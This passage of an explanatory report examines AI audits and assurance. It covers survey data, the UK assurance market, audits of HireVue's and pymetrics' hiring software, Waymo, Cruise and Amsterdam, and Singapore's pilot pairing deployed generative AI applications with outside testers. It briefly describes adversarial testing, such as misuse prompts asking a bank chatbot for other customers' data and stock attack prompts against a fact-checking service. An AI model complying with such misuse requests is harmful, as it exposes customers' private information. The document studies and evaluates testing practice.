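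Of the firms that completed the full survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews of their systems. A bank can monitor a bought-in model without the vendor's help, but other checks require that help. In the survey, 34% of respondents named limited transparency as a major constraint on using outside suppliers' AI.

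If many banks buy the same model, one independent audit could serve them all, at far less cost than each bank investigating the vendor separately. Each bank would still need to test the model on its own customers. If every bank instead relies on the vendor's own testing, one poor test can mislead them all.

### The UK assurance market

The UK government estimates that 524 companies were operating in the country's AI assurance market in 2024. Together they employed about 12,500 people and produced £1.01 billion in gross value added (the value of their output minus the goods and services they bought to produce it), an average of about 24 people and £1.9 million per company. The government believes the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to the use of AI come down. This would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years, so the figure is better read as an ambition than a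 forecast.

The £1.01 billion market covers AI assurance of every kind, including software tools as well as services, so it doesn't measure what British organisations spend on independent audits. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) puts the number of specialised AI assurance companies at around 80, or about 15% of the total. Some specialists may sell only software, and large accounting firms can audit AI without specialising in it, so this isn't a count of independent auditors either. The government says that third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market.

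The government names four barriers that hold back AI assurance firms: uncertain quality, a shortage of skills, poor access to information and too little joint research. Uncertain quality makes it hard for a good firm to stand out. Buyers cannot easily judge the certificates that assurance professionals hold, and some assurance tools may be faulty. The government cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. A hospital choosing between two auditors therefore has little besides their reputations and prices to judge them by.

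The skills shortage affects small and large audit firms differently. Practitioners told Groves and colleagues that an audit needs technical, legal and risk management knowledge, which one person is unlikely to have in depth. A small firm may be unable to afford a team that covers all three. Larger firms can, but assurance providers told the DRCF that such firms may lack expertise in narrow fields such as facial recognition and recruitment algorithms. An employer that wants its hiring software audited could therefore struggle to find a firm with both enough staff and the specialist knowledge.

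The DRCF found that larger providers were more likely to offer a full technical audit, while smaller ones with less experience often reviewed only governance. So two employers could both report paying for an AI audit even though only one had its software tested.

These barriers make it hard for independent firms to provide good audits, but the firms also have too few customers. Better auditors would not fix that shortage where most of the harm falls on people outside the organisation that would commission the audit.

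### Why clients come

Many of the assurance providers that the DRCF's regulators interviewed for their 2024 review said that reputation was the main reason clients sought their services. An organisation with this motive needs something it can show other people, and a lenient auditor's report may be enough.

Providers also saw foreign regulation becoming a stronger motive. They mentioned the EU's AI Act and New York's hiring law, and said they were prioritising work on international rules. They were not yet ready to offer assurance for some British regimes, such as the one for online safety. This suggests that a law can create an assurance industry outside its own borders, at least where companies sell into the jurisdiction that passed it. Providers are therefore also vulnerable to changes abroad. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules, for example, may have delayed some of the work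 they expected.

A year after the DRCF's review, Groves and colleagues published interviews with 15 people who worked in assurance, model evaluation, technical standards, or training and certification. The researchers are from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit. Their interviewees also saw regulation as a major force in the industry's development. But governments were becoming less willing to regulate AI, and some interviewees expected commercial motives to matter more.

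Groves and colleagues suggest that companies might commission audits to prevent an embarrassing failure, win customers or reassure investors that they have reduced the risk of an expensive mistake. They recommend that the audit industry explain how its work supports clients' business goals as well as accountability. This is sensible advice for selling audits, but it works best where business goals and accountability coincide, as they do more often for hospitals than for employers.

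### Why clients stay away

The providers' most common explanation to the DRCF was that many companies knew too little about AI and data to see the value of an outside check, or were unaware that their models carried risks. Some larger providers responded by training their clients. Others met resistance because a review might delay a product's launch.

Even a willing client may struggle to give an auditor access. Some audit providers therefore second staff to the client's team, while others inspect systems remotely. Secondment gives the auditor a much better view of how people use the system, but an auditor who spends months alongside the client's staff may find it harder to criticise them.

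Clients have reason to doubt the auditors too. Groves and colleagues point out that companies have little evidence for judging a provider's quality, and that practitioners disagree about what good work looks like. A manager who declines to spend $60,000 on a report of unknown value may understand the risks of AI well, though the provider could mistake the refusal for ignorance.

The main weakness of asking assurance providers why business is slow is that they know the clients who came and some who nearly did, but not the organisations that never called. They also have a commercial interest in some of the answers. Those the DRCF interviewed widely thought that regulators could help drive demand for assurance. They may be right, but they would also profit from it. Interviews with hospitals and employers that considered an audit and decided against one would be better evidence.

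The same caution applies to a survey by the accounting and advisory firm Grant Thornton, which found that 78% of executives lacked strong confidence that they would pass an AI audit. Grant Thornton sells such services, so it benefits when executives worry about failing. The finding also doesn't mean that 78% would fail, because an executive who thinks a pass is likely but not certain also lacks strong confidence. That doubt is reasonable when the criteria for AI audits are so unsettled. Some of the 22% who felt strongly confident may never have looked for problems.

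### What self-reports miss

The person who fills in a survey may not know how their organisation checks its AI. The American Hospital Association wrote to each hospital's chief executive and asked for replies from whoever knew most about the hospital's health IT, typically the chief information officer. But in 2024, IT staff were responsible for evaluating predictive AI at only 41% of the hospitals that used it. Special AI committees (66%) and department heads (60%) were responsible more often.

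This may explain why so many answers were "don't know". In 2024, 21% of hospitals using predictive AI did not know how many of their models had been checked for bias, and 15% did not know how many had been checked for accuracy. Only about 5% reported checking none for bias, and 3% none for accuracy. The true shares that checked none are probably higher, because if a hospital's chief information officer has never heard of a bias test, there may not have been one.

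The hospital survey also has almost no information on independent audits. Chang and colleagues list five groups that might be accountable for evaluation, all of them inside the hospital or its health system. Most of the checks hospitals reported are therefore likely to be second-party, in ISO's terms. They may be good checks, but the 71% and 57% figures don't measure the share of hospitals with independently audited models.

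Asking directly about independent audits would have its own problems, because people in the field disagree about what the terms mean. Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed, particularly those with experience in financial services, wanted to reserve "audit" for work with a precise regulatory meaning. Others used it as shorthand for whatever they sold. Groves and colleagues call an assessment second-party if the assessor has a contract with the organisation under review. By that definition, a hospital that pays an outside firm to examine its AI governance has had a second-party audit, but ISO could class the same work as third-party. The hospital could therefore honestly answer either yes or no to the survey question "Have you had a third-party audit?"

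Counting organisations instead of models can also mislead. A hospital that has tested 25 of its 40 models counts as having checked "most" of them, while a rural hospital that has not tested its only model counts as having checked none. The first hospital gets the better survey result, although it runs 15 untested models and the second runs one.

Both surveys also leave gaps in the AI they cover. Hospitals answered the questions on accuracy and bias only for predictive models, but another study is titled *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*. A hospital could test every risk score without checking the software that drafts its doctors' notes. The British survey includes generative AI, which made up 56% of the systems firms reported. But questions about AI agents appeared only in the full version, which 91 of the 196 firms did not complete.

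Financial firms have a further reason to give flattering answers when their own regulators run the survey. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) presented anonymised and aggregated results, which protects firms from public embarrassment, but they may still worry about what their supervisors will think. A firm with a weak testing programme could also decline to take part.

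Regulators can learn more by examining firms than by sending them questionnaires. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (October 2026) set out examples of good practice and areas for improvement, drawn partly from its supervisory work. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports a warning from lawyers that the regulator had detected failings at more than 200 companies. Lawyers who advise on compliance have an interest in raising the alarm, and the companies may not be the ones that answered the survey. Even so, the warning is a reason not to infer from the 94% of firms with AI policies that nearly all firms manage AI well.

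Researchers learn little about the quality of a check even from an honest and well-informed answer. A hospital could report that it had checked for bias in its model for predicting patient deterioration after comparing error rates for men and women on one month of records, or after spending a year studying missed cases by sex, race and age. Researchers would learn more by asking when the hospital last tested the model, how many patients the test covered and what the hospital changed afterwards.

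## Case reports of organisations that commissioned an audit

Case reports can show what a check involved and whether anything changed afterwards, but few organisations let outsiders read about the result. The fullest records concern HireVue and pymetrics, two American companies that sold hiring software and wanted employers to trust it. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, used an outside auditor to confirm that it follows industry standards. Its rival Cruise called in investigators after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Amsterdam dropped a welfare model after a closely watched trial.

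### HireVue's audit

HireVue's software assesses job candidates from recorded video interviews and games. The privacy group EPIC complained about it to the US Federal Trade Commission. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, the company used a secret algorithm to judge applicants by their appearance and falsely denied using facial recognition. HireVue then hired ORCAA to carry out an audit. ORCAA is a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book on harmful algorithms. Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) suggests that damage control may have been part of the motive.

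ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2021) covers work done in April and May 2020 on one use of the software, a set of ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. The software scored candidates on eight qualities, such as communication and adaptability, and ranked them. The highest-ranked went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

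ORCAA read HireVue's documents and interviewed its staff, one of its clients, a fairness researcher, and organisations that represent minority and neuro-atypical candidates. It asked each how the algorithm could fail and what a failure would mean for them. It did not examine the code or the training data. The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) reports that HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said the company had not limited ORCAA's access and that ORCAA chose to concentrate on how the algorithm affects people.

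The main legal test in American hiring is the four-fifths rule. If 75% of men and 70% of women pass an assessment, the impact ratio (the lower rate divided by the higher) is 0.93. A ratio below 0.8 suggests that the assessment is harming the group with the lower rate. HireVue's policy was not to release an assessment if its ratio was clearly below 0.8 and the gap was too large to be explained by chance. ORCAA concluded that the assessments met the legal standard for race, ethnicity, gender and age, but it relied on HireVue's account of its own tests.

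ORCAA also concluded that the model accurately predicted the scores that trained human reviewers would have given the same candidates. This does not show that the model was fair, because if the reviewers tended to mark down people with strong accents, an accurate model would do the same. HireVue was still studying the effect of accents when ORCAA wrote its report. The audit did not examine whether the scores predicted how well people did the job.

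The interviews led to a discovery that a check of the four-fifths rule would probably have missed. HireVue set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score because they contained too little speech for the algorithm. An analysis prompted by the audit found that this happened more often to some ethnic groups than others, largely because minority candidates gave more very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue then started scoring short answers by algorithm. ORCAA reports that this closed the gap, but not whether it raised or lowered candidates' scores, which would matter more to them.

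ORCAA lists 20 steps that HireVue was taking in response to people's concerns. HireVue began six of them before the audit and had completed four others since. The other ten were under way or planned. ORCAA relied on HireVue's own account of the status of each step. The audit probably caused some improvements, such as clearer instructions for candidates, but nobody outside the company confirmed them.

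### How HireVue described the result

HireVue (2021) announced the audit in a press release that overstated ORCAA's findings. ORCAA had written that "the assessments work as advertised" on fairness and bias, referring to the ready-made assessments it had examined. HireVue quoted this sentence but replaced "the" with "[HireVue]", which made it apply to the company's assessments in general. HireVue also called the audited assessment "a representative use case", although ORCAA had written that the use was "not necessarily common or representative" of the company's business.

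The difference matters to buyers because HireVue also sold custom assessments, which ORCAA did not examine. These could predict outcomes such as a candidate's future sales or performance reviews. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* concludes that HireVue misrepresented the audit, and that the audit left out the kinds of model most likely to be biased.

HireVue replied, correctly, that its press release specified which assessment ORCAA had audited. Zuloaga added that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use, and that the one they picked overlapped substantially with what most candidates go through. ORCAA had also encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging case, which may have made the audit harder to pass. None of this explains why the press release contradicted the auditor on whether the case was representative.

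The timing also made the audit look more effective than it was, because HireVue announced the audit and the end of its visual analysis on the same day. Visual analysis had attracted much of the criticism, but HireVue had stopped building it into new assessments in early 2020, before ORCAA's work. The company attributed the decision to its own research, which found that analysing language had made the visual data nearly redundant.

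Liz O'Sullivan, who co-founded a company that monitors algorithms for bias, told The Markup that turning ORCAA's careful analysis into marketing undermined the whole field. An auditor could guard against this by requiring clients to get its approval before publicly describing an audit's results. O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment on the HireVue audit, so readers had to compare the report with the press release themselves.

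HireVue said it had made ORCAA's report public, but Brookings says the company put it behind a non-disclosure agreement. Both could be right if readers had to accept terms before downloading it. HireVue had also commissioned a specialist in workplace psychology to audit its assessments, and it published that report, dated October 2020 (HireVue, 2021). The report includes a section on fairness and test bias, so employers could ask for outside evidence besides ORCAA's work.

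### The pymetrics audit

pymetrics sold a set of computer games that were meant to reveal mental traits. A client's existing employees played the games, and pymetrics trained a model to find applicants who played like the best of them. The company advertised its models as fair, and an audit could back that up. Its chief executive, Frida Polli, told Fortune (2019) that it was close to hiring an expert third party and planned to publish the results by summer 2020.

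A team at Northeastern University did the work that summer. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues) explains that the team examined a single claim, that every model pymetrics released complied with the four-fifths rule for gender and race. Before starting, the team agreed not to question the choice of rule or test combined groups such as Black women. It also did not examine whether the games predict job performance.

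The researchers thought that refusing payment would make them look more independent, but would also limit auditing to people with other income and leave graduate students working for nothing. They had pymetrics pay the university a grant in instalments, all of it before they delivered their findings. The contract let them publish a bad result after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix the problem. Wilson's *Algorithm Audits* explains that the contract, budget and work plan are public, along with an agreement in which the lead auditor promised not to work for any competitor of pymetrics. That promise protects the company's secrets, but it doesn't protect the audit, because it doesn't stop him from working for pymetrics.

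pymetrics gave the team its source code, internal manuals and records of seven completed client projects, one of them with the full data. It had more than 600 active projects that year, so the sample was about 1% of them. pymetrics picked five of the seven itself, at random by its own account. The researchers kept their tests secret from the company, and at the end they watched an employee build and release a model to confirm that the code they had studied was the code in use.

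They then tried to trick the system into approving a biased model. They imagined, for example, a client that supplied data only from white men, or had one employee play the games 50 times and passed off the results as those of 50 people. The attacks failed because every route through the code led to the fairness test. However, nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from uploading a model without testing it. To guard against this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of over 100 questions, which a second data scientist reviewed. The researchers judged this a reasonable safeguard.

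In their most technical test, the researchers examined how pymetrics handled missing data. Some players skip parts of the games, and pymetrics filled each gap with the median value for all players. Black players had more gaps than other groups, so more of their values were estimates. The researchers compared seven ways of filling gaps and found the median the least realistic. But when they filled the gaps more realistically and repeated the fairness test on one real model, its impact ratios barely changed, and it still passed.

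That model passed at every cut-off up to 80, on a scale where a higher cut-off lets fewer applicants through. pymetrics itself tested at 50 and 70. The cut-off matters because the ratio between two groups' pass rates can fall when an employer is very selective. For example, the ratio of women's pass rate to men's might be 0.9 at an easy cut-off (45% of women and 50% of men) but 0.7 at a strict one (7% and 10%). An employer that interviewed only the top few per cent of applicants would therefore need its own test.

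The researchers concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit. They could not fully check whether the players in the fairness test resembled real applicants, because the test included only people who had volunteered their race and gender. pymetrics had studied this itself and found no sign that some groups were less likely to answer. It also retested models on real applicants after release. The researchers found this reassuring, but they did not audit the retesting.

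Apart from a redacted section on how pymetrics trains its models, the report is public and detailed. Brookings notes that it does not give impact ratios for the models that clients were using. It also does not record any change that pymetrics made as a result of the audit, though the auditors encourage the company to publish its evidence that the games work. The auditors wrote the report alone but later wrote a conference paper, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, with four pymetrics employees, including Polli. Co-writing a paper with the audited company gives an auditor a small stake in the company's reputation.

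### Why one audit went deeper

Brookings judges the pymetrics audit much more thorough than HireVue's. It points out that the pymetrics auditors were academics with other means of support, while HireVue's auditor was a firm that depended on its clients' fees. This fits the evidence from Gujarat, where auditors reported more honestly when plants stopped paying them. But one audit of each kind is too few to separate the effect of the auditor from that of the client. pymetrics had already published some of its code and made a precise, testable claim.

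The auditors also had different aims. The Northeastern team checked whether the software did what pymetrics said it did, while ORCAA found out what worried the people affected by the software it audited, which is closer to an impact assessment. An employer would want both kinds of audit, because software can comply with the four-fifths rule and still confuse the people who have to use it.

Ryan Carrier, who runs the audit training organisation ForHumanity, said that neither company's report was an audit, according to HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022). This seems too harsh on the pymetrics report, because the researchers tested the system against a written criterion and reached a verdict, as ISO's definition requires.

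Polli and Kevin Parker, HireVue's former chief executive, said the audits had helped build trust in their companies and in the industry, according to HR Brew's *Eliminating bias from automated recruiting is easier said than done* (2022). The experiments with labels suggest that HireVue's audit, though much shallower, could have earned about as much trust as the audit of Polli's company.

### Showing readiness: URAC and Waymo

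In regulated sectors, organisations often want to show that they manage AI properly before anyone forces them to. *Under the Microscope* (Gaikwad, 2026) offers lessons from going through URAC's accreditation, which its title calls the first for AI in health care. URAC judges a company's governance rather than its tools. Companies are also more likely to write about an accreditation that went well.

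Waymo has used the German testing company TÜV SÜD in a similar way. TÜV SÜD first reviewed how Waymo's cars and staff deal with police, firefighters and ambulance crews. Waymo (2024) reports that TÜV SÜD took part in tests on a closed course, where the cars had to recognise instructions from officers and handle accident scenes. This is the only part of its audits in which Waymo describes the auditor checking how the cars behave.

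The next two audits dealt with procedures. One covered how Waymo builds its safety case, the formal, evidence-based argument that its cars are safe enough for public roads. The other covered remote assistance, in which a person in an office gives advice when a car's software is uncertain about a situation. Waymo (2025) reports that TÜV SÜD read policies, interviewed staff and spent several days watching the remote assistance operation. TÜV SÜD found that both programmes followed industry best practice, and that the safety case programme also met an international standard.

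Waymo's announcements summarise the results without giving the full reports or the terms of payment. Most of the criteria came from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, told Senator Edward Markey that it had led the group's work on defining remote assistance. It makes sense for companies to help write the standards because they know the work best, but they have no reason to write one that they would fail.

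In its reply to the same senator, published with Aurora's, Waymo cited the remote assistance audit in an answer about cybersecurity and said the audit had covered it. Waymo's original announcement does not mention cybersecurity. The audit may well have included it, but without the report, the senator could not tell what TÜV SÜD had tested.

On 12 January 2026, two months after Waymo announced that audit, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children and queried a remote assistance agent about whether the bus had active signals. The agent wrongly replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026)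 reports that Waymo had already recalled its cars in December, after Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year.

Companies had assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from his office, argues that this incident casts doubt on that assurance. It also asks whether the agent held a US driving licence, because Waymo's agents in the Philippines need only a local one. According to the NTSB, however, this agent was in Michigan.

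One wrong answer does not prove the audit wrong, since even a well-trained workforce makes mistakes. But companies that follow good procedures can have very different error rates. An auditor could instead check the agents' answers to a random sample of requests against the video, and compare the share of wrong answers with a limit set beforehand. Outsiders cannot even estimate how many answers the agents give, because all seven companies that Markey asked refused to disclose how often their cars get help.

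The public can learn more about safety from Waymo's crash record than from these audits, because the record counts harm directly. Waymo told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in the same areas, though the company made this comparison itself.

### After harm: Cruise

Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, sought an outside review when it was already in serious trouble. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars and accused the company of misrepresenting their safety.

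Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had dealt with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Both firms could question employees and read internal records, far more access than most AI auditors get. Exponent found that the car had mistaken the crash for a side impact, so it pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Cruise's staff had shown officials a video of the crash without pointing out the dragging, and poor internet connections may have kept some officials from seeing it.

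Cruise published the findings in January 2024. By then it had recalled its cars to change the software and its chief executive had resigned, so the public reports did more to explain the failure than to change what the company did.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators. In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. This makes the law firm's conclusion seem too favourable to Cruise. A law firm has duties to the client that hires it, so its investigation is weaker evidence of the client's good faith than of what went wrong mechanically. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

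### Under public scrutiny: Amsterdam

Amsterdam's case is different because the city was ready to abandon its system. It had built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation. The subject was sensitive in the Netherlands because the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The city consulted outside experts and a council that represents welfare recipients, and the council opposed the project.

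Early tests showed that the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. The developers adjusted the training data, which reduced the gap, and in 2023 the city tried the model on real applications. This time, it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants and women. It also showed no clear advantage over the city's caseworkers. The city ended the project that November.

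The decisive results came from the city's own trial, so in ISO's terms this was a first-party check. Outside experts improved the model and made the city more careful, but none issued a verdict that stopped the project. The case suggests that an organisation willing to act on poor results may not need an outsider to report them. Amsterdam had decided what the model was supposed to achieve and could see that it had not done so. The city later gave journalists unusually full access to the model and the results, which let outsiders check the city's reasoning.

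### When the checks took place

By the time an auditor arrives, a bad result may be very expensive for the organisation to accept.

| Case | Stage | What a bad result would have put at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Trial before full launch | The cost of developing the model |
| HireVue | In use | Sales to over 700 customers |
| pymetrics | In use | Over 600 active client projects |
| Waymo | In use | A taxi service giving hundreds of thousands of rides a week |
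| Cruise | After an injury and a suspension | Little that the company had not already lost |

Amsterdam could drop its model with little disruption because no caseworker depended on it yet. If ORCAA had found HireVue's assessments unlawful, hundreds of employers might have had to reconsider past hiring decisions, and some rejected candidates would have had grounds to sue. Such consequences give a vendor with many customers a reason to keep an audit narrow, even if it means well. It would be better to bring in the auditor during a trial, when both sides can more easily accept an unfavourable finding.

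No buyer requested any of these audits before a purchase. HireVue and pymetrics were vendors, and Waymo, Cruise and Amsterdam used their own systems. An employer considering HireVue's software could read ORCAA's report, but would not learn from it how the software treats that employer's own applicants. A buyer is in a good position to demand a test of this before signing the contract, because the vendor still wants the sale.

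Checks at renewal come mostly from legal requirements, such as New York's yearly bias audits, whose records include HireVue's tools. Harver, a later owner of the pymetrics assessments, has published the summary of a bias audit by BABL AI. The audit covers combinations of race and gender, which the Northeastern team had agreed to leave out. In the summary, Harver tells candidates that the audit indicates compliance with the requirements, "ensuring that our tools are fair and unbiased". Comparing pass rates by race and gender cannot ensure that, because applicants with a disability, for example, could do badly on the games without affecting those figures.

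### The audits that nobody publishes

HireVue, pymetrics and Waymo all announced good results, but this is weak evidence of how AI systems usually fare. Auditors told The Markup that non-disclosure agreements almost always cover their reports. Suppose that clients commission 100 audits and half the systems fail. If clients publish 40% of the passes and 4% of the failures, the public sees 20 good reports and two bad ones. Someone who read all 22 would think that 91% of systems pass.

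Many proposed audits never take place. O'Neil said that she most often loses a job because lawyers advise the company against it. They told her that if she found a problem it could not fix, the company would have "lost plausible deniability". Companies that expect bad news therefore drop out early, and those that remain are more likely to have good systems or to have chosen an audit question they can pass.

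Even when an organisation finds a serious fault, it may tell nobody. Brookings recounts that Amazon discovered its software for analysing CVs was biased against women and eventually shut it down, but the public learned of this only when a Reuters reporter uncovered it years later. Amazon acted responsibly in shutting the software down, but other companies building similar tools could not learn from the mistake.

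The bad results that did reach the public came from Cruise, whose failure was already in the news, and from Amsterdam, a public body that had promised openness. For other organisations, a contract like the one pymetrics signed is a partial remedy. The company gave up its right to suppress the findings before it knew what they would be, which makes its pass more credible. But a company that expected to fail would not have signed, so such contracts can reliably reveal bad systems only if the client is required to sign.

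## Trials that paired deployed systems with outside testers

In Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which ran from February to May 2025, 16 specialist firms tested 17 AI applications in ten industries, including banking and health care. The organiser was the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). It set the rules, helped to match organisations with testers, and published a report on each case. By contrast, a company that arranges its own audit usually decides whether anyone else reads the result.

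All the applications used generative AI, which is harder to test than a model that produces a score. A tester can compare a hospital's risk scores with what happened to the patients. But a generative application writes text, and several answers may be acceptable. The same question can also produce a different answer the next day. The tester has to find realistic questions, work out what a good answer would contain, and choose who or what will mark the answers.

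### The rules of the pilot

AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* gives five ground rules:

1. The application had to use at least one large language model, or a model that also handles other material such as images.
2. It had to be live or intended to go live.
3. The exercise had to be technical testing, not a check on whether staff followed procedures.
4. The tester had to examine the application, not just the underlying model.
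5. The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application.

The fourth rule matters because the same model can pass or fail a test for invented content depending on the prompts and the subject. Resaro, which tested two of the 17 applications, reports this in *Evaluating Accuracy and Preventing Misuse in a GenAI Anti-Money Laundering Assistant*. The third rule made the pilot nearly the opposite of AstraZeneca's audit, in which the auditors looked at no model outputs.

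The fifth rule kept the tester separate from the deployer but left the deployer with much of the control. According to the AI Verify Foundation, each deployer named the risks that mattered most to it, and the testing covered some of them. The rules did not require a pass mark, so most of the work was evaluation rather than audit.

According to the AI Verify Foundation, 16 of the 17 applications were already in use, seven of them in a trial version or with a limited group of users. In 12 cases, a person was part of the workflow. These were mostly tools for an organisation's own staff, so the pilot provides less evidence about applications that deal directly with the public.

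### A hospital's colonoscopy summaries

Changi General Hospital, a large public hospital in Singapore, had built an application that reads the reports on a patient's colonoscopy and any tissue removed. It picks out eight facts, such as the number and size of the polyps, and recommends follow-up under US guidelines. The hospital wanted to use it widely without a person checking every summary. To do that, it needed an automatic measure of accuracy that agreed with its doctors' judgements, but it wasn't sure the ready-made metric it had been using was good enough.

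AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes how SoftServe, a software consultancy, tested the application. The hospital provided about 100 anonymised past reports, along with the facts and recommendations that medical experts considered correct for them. SoftServe's scripts compared the application's eight facts, and then its recommendations, with those of the experts. Because the guidelines are a set of rules, SoftServe could also write them as code and check whether each recommendation followed from the facts. This approach needed no second AI model to mark the answers.

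Checking the two steps separately showed that the application sometimes got a fact wrong and still made the right recommendation. A check of the recommendations alone would have missed these errors. Suppose a patient has several polyps, one of them large, and either finding is a reason for an early repeat examination. If the application misreads the size, its recommendation is still correct. But if the next patient has only one large polyp, the same mistake would delay the examination.

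SoftServe's code was incomplete too, because it did not cover some unusual cases. The case report also suggests that extracting facts one at a time is much more accurate than extracting all eight at once. This comparison is doubtful because the facts extracted one at a time seem to have been the reference answers, so they would have been compared with themselves and matched however well the application worked.

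The hospital and SoftServe kept the scores confidential. Even a very good score on 100 reports could not have justified removing the human check. If the application had got 95 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be from 89% to 98%. With 950 right out of 1,000, the range would narrow to between 93% and 96%. The case report states that 100 documents cannot capture the variety of real ones, and mentions 1,000 as a possible target.

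It records only one change, a small one to the prompt that made the application list its facts in a fixed format for the test. It recommends showing the source text beside each fact and sending uncertain cases to a person, but does not record whether the hospital did either.

### An anti-money-laundering assistant

The second case concerns FinMate, a tool for banks, but the participant was its vendor, Tookitaki. FinMate summarises each alert about possible money laundering and has a chatbot that answers investigators' questions. AI Verify Foundation's *FinMate* (2025) gives the two main risks as false or missing facts, which could lead an investigator to the wrong decision, and misuse by a bank's own staff.

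No client data was available, so Resaro created artificial alerts whose facts it knew. It tested 400 summaries: 200 in English for alerts of varying size, 100 in Mandarin, and 100 based on data with deliberate errors, such as misspelt names and negative ages. It also asked the chatbot 300 questions, some of which broke the rules, for example by requesting another customer's personal information or tips on closing alerts automatically.

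A language model extracted the facts from FinMate's answers, and software compared them with the known facts. The main metrics were precision, the share of stated facts that are correct, and recall, the share of known facts that the answer includes. If an alert has ten key facts and the summary states eight facts, six of them correct, precision is 75% and recall is 60%. An investigator needs both to be high, because an entirely accurate summary can still leave out the most suspicious transaction.

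The case report gives no scores. Tookitaki's founder, Abhishek Chatterjee, says in Resaro's account that the work significantly improved the company's testing practices and made the product more resilient, but he doesn't describe any specific changes. Resaro writes that its scrutiny helped confirm that "governance controls were airtight". A test of this size cannot show that, because even if FinMate had refused 300 forbidden requests in a row, up to about 1% of such requests could still get through, and only some of the 300 questions were forbidden ones. As with HireVue, the public has a confident summary and no numbers to check it against, though here the tester wrote the summary.

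### Banks that could not share their data

Two banks had the real data that Tookitaki lacked but could not share it. UOB, a Singapore bank, uses a chatbot to answer staff questions about companies' public reports. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Internal GenAI Chatbot* (2025), the bank withheld its actual prompts and the answers its experts had already checked. The accounting and consulting firm PwC instead chose ten companies arbitrarily and worked out the correct answers, which the bank then reviewed. The testing was done by hand in a separate copy of the system to avoid disturbing other applications.

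According to the case report, the results are only a proxy for the chatbot's real performance. So after 520 hours of work, the outside tester could not determine how accurate the chatbot was in daily use, though the bank's own staff had the material to do so. The access problems found in other audits remained even though both sides had volunteered.

Standard Chartered's application drafts emails from the bank's staff to wealthy clients. AI Verify Foundation's *Wealth Relationship Manager Client Engagement Mail* (2025) explains that the bank supplied 20 invented customers, then worked with the outside tester, PwC, to create more, including unusual ones. PwC turned the application's instructions into a checklist, which covered things like words that promise a return, and measured how many of the requirements each draft met. This is a good way to find out whether the application follows its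 instructions, but it can't show whether the instructions are the right ones.

Invented cases can also leave out what causes harm. *AI-enabled Candidate Screening and Evaluation (HR)* (AI Verify Foundation, 2025) describes Fairly AI's test of software that scores interview answers. Fairly AI created candidates of different sexes and races who all gave identical answers, then calculated impact ratios, with the four-fifths rule as the threshold. A gap would show that the software reacts to a candidate's identity. But HireVue's problem with short answers arose because some groups answered differently, and a test with identical answers would not detect that. An employer should want both this test and one on real applicants.

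### Who marks the answers

Testers in 14 of the 17 cases used a language model as a judge, and in 13 they used human reviewers, often to check the automated judge. Automated judges are useful because they can check thousands of emails, which no bank will pay experts to read. However, a judge that is right most of the time can still produce a badly wrong error rate. For example, if 50 of 1,000 emails contain a false statement, a judge that catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the good emails will flag 45 bad emails and 95 good ones. The error rate then appears to be 14% instead of 5%. If experts read a random sample of both the flagged and unflagged emails, the tester can estimate the judge's mistakes and correct the error rate.

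The details of the method can also add errors. To test UOB's chatbot for invented content, PwC had a model break each answer into clauses and search the source document for relevant passages. A clause counted as a contradiction if a passage conflicted with it, and as invented if the search found nothing relevant. A true statement could therefore count as invented if the search missed the relevant passage.

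Advai, a British testing company, tried 450 ready-made test questions on CheckMate, a volunteer-run service that checks suspicious messages. AI Verify Foundation's *On-demand Scam and Online Fact-checker Using Agentic Workflow* (2025) reports that these questions were not a strong indicator of how well the service withstood attack. This is probably because CheckMate accepts only certain inputs and reviews its outputs, so it behaves differently from a general chatbot that uses the same model. Advai's experts also wrote 386 prompts of their own and used a language model to produce variations.

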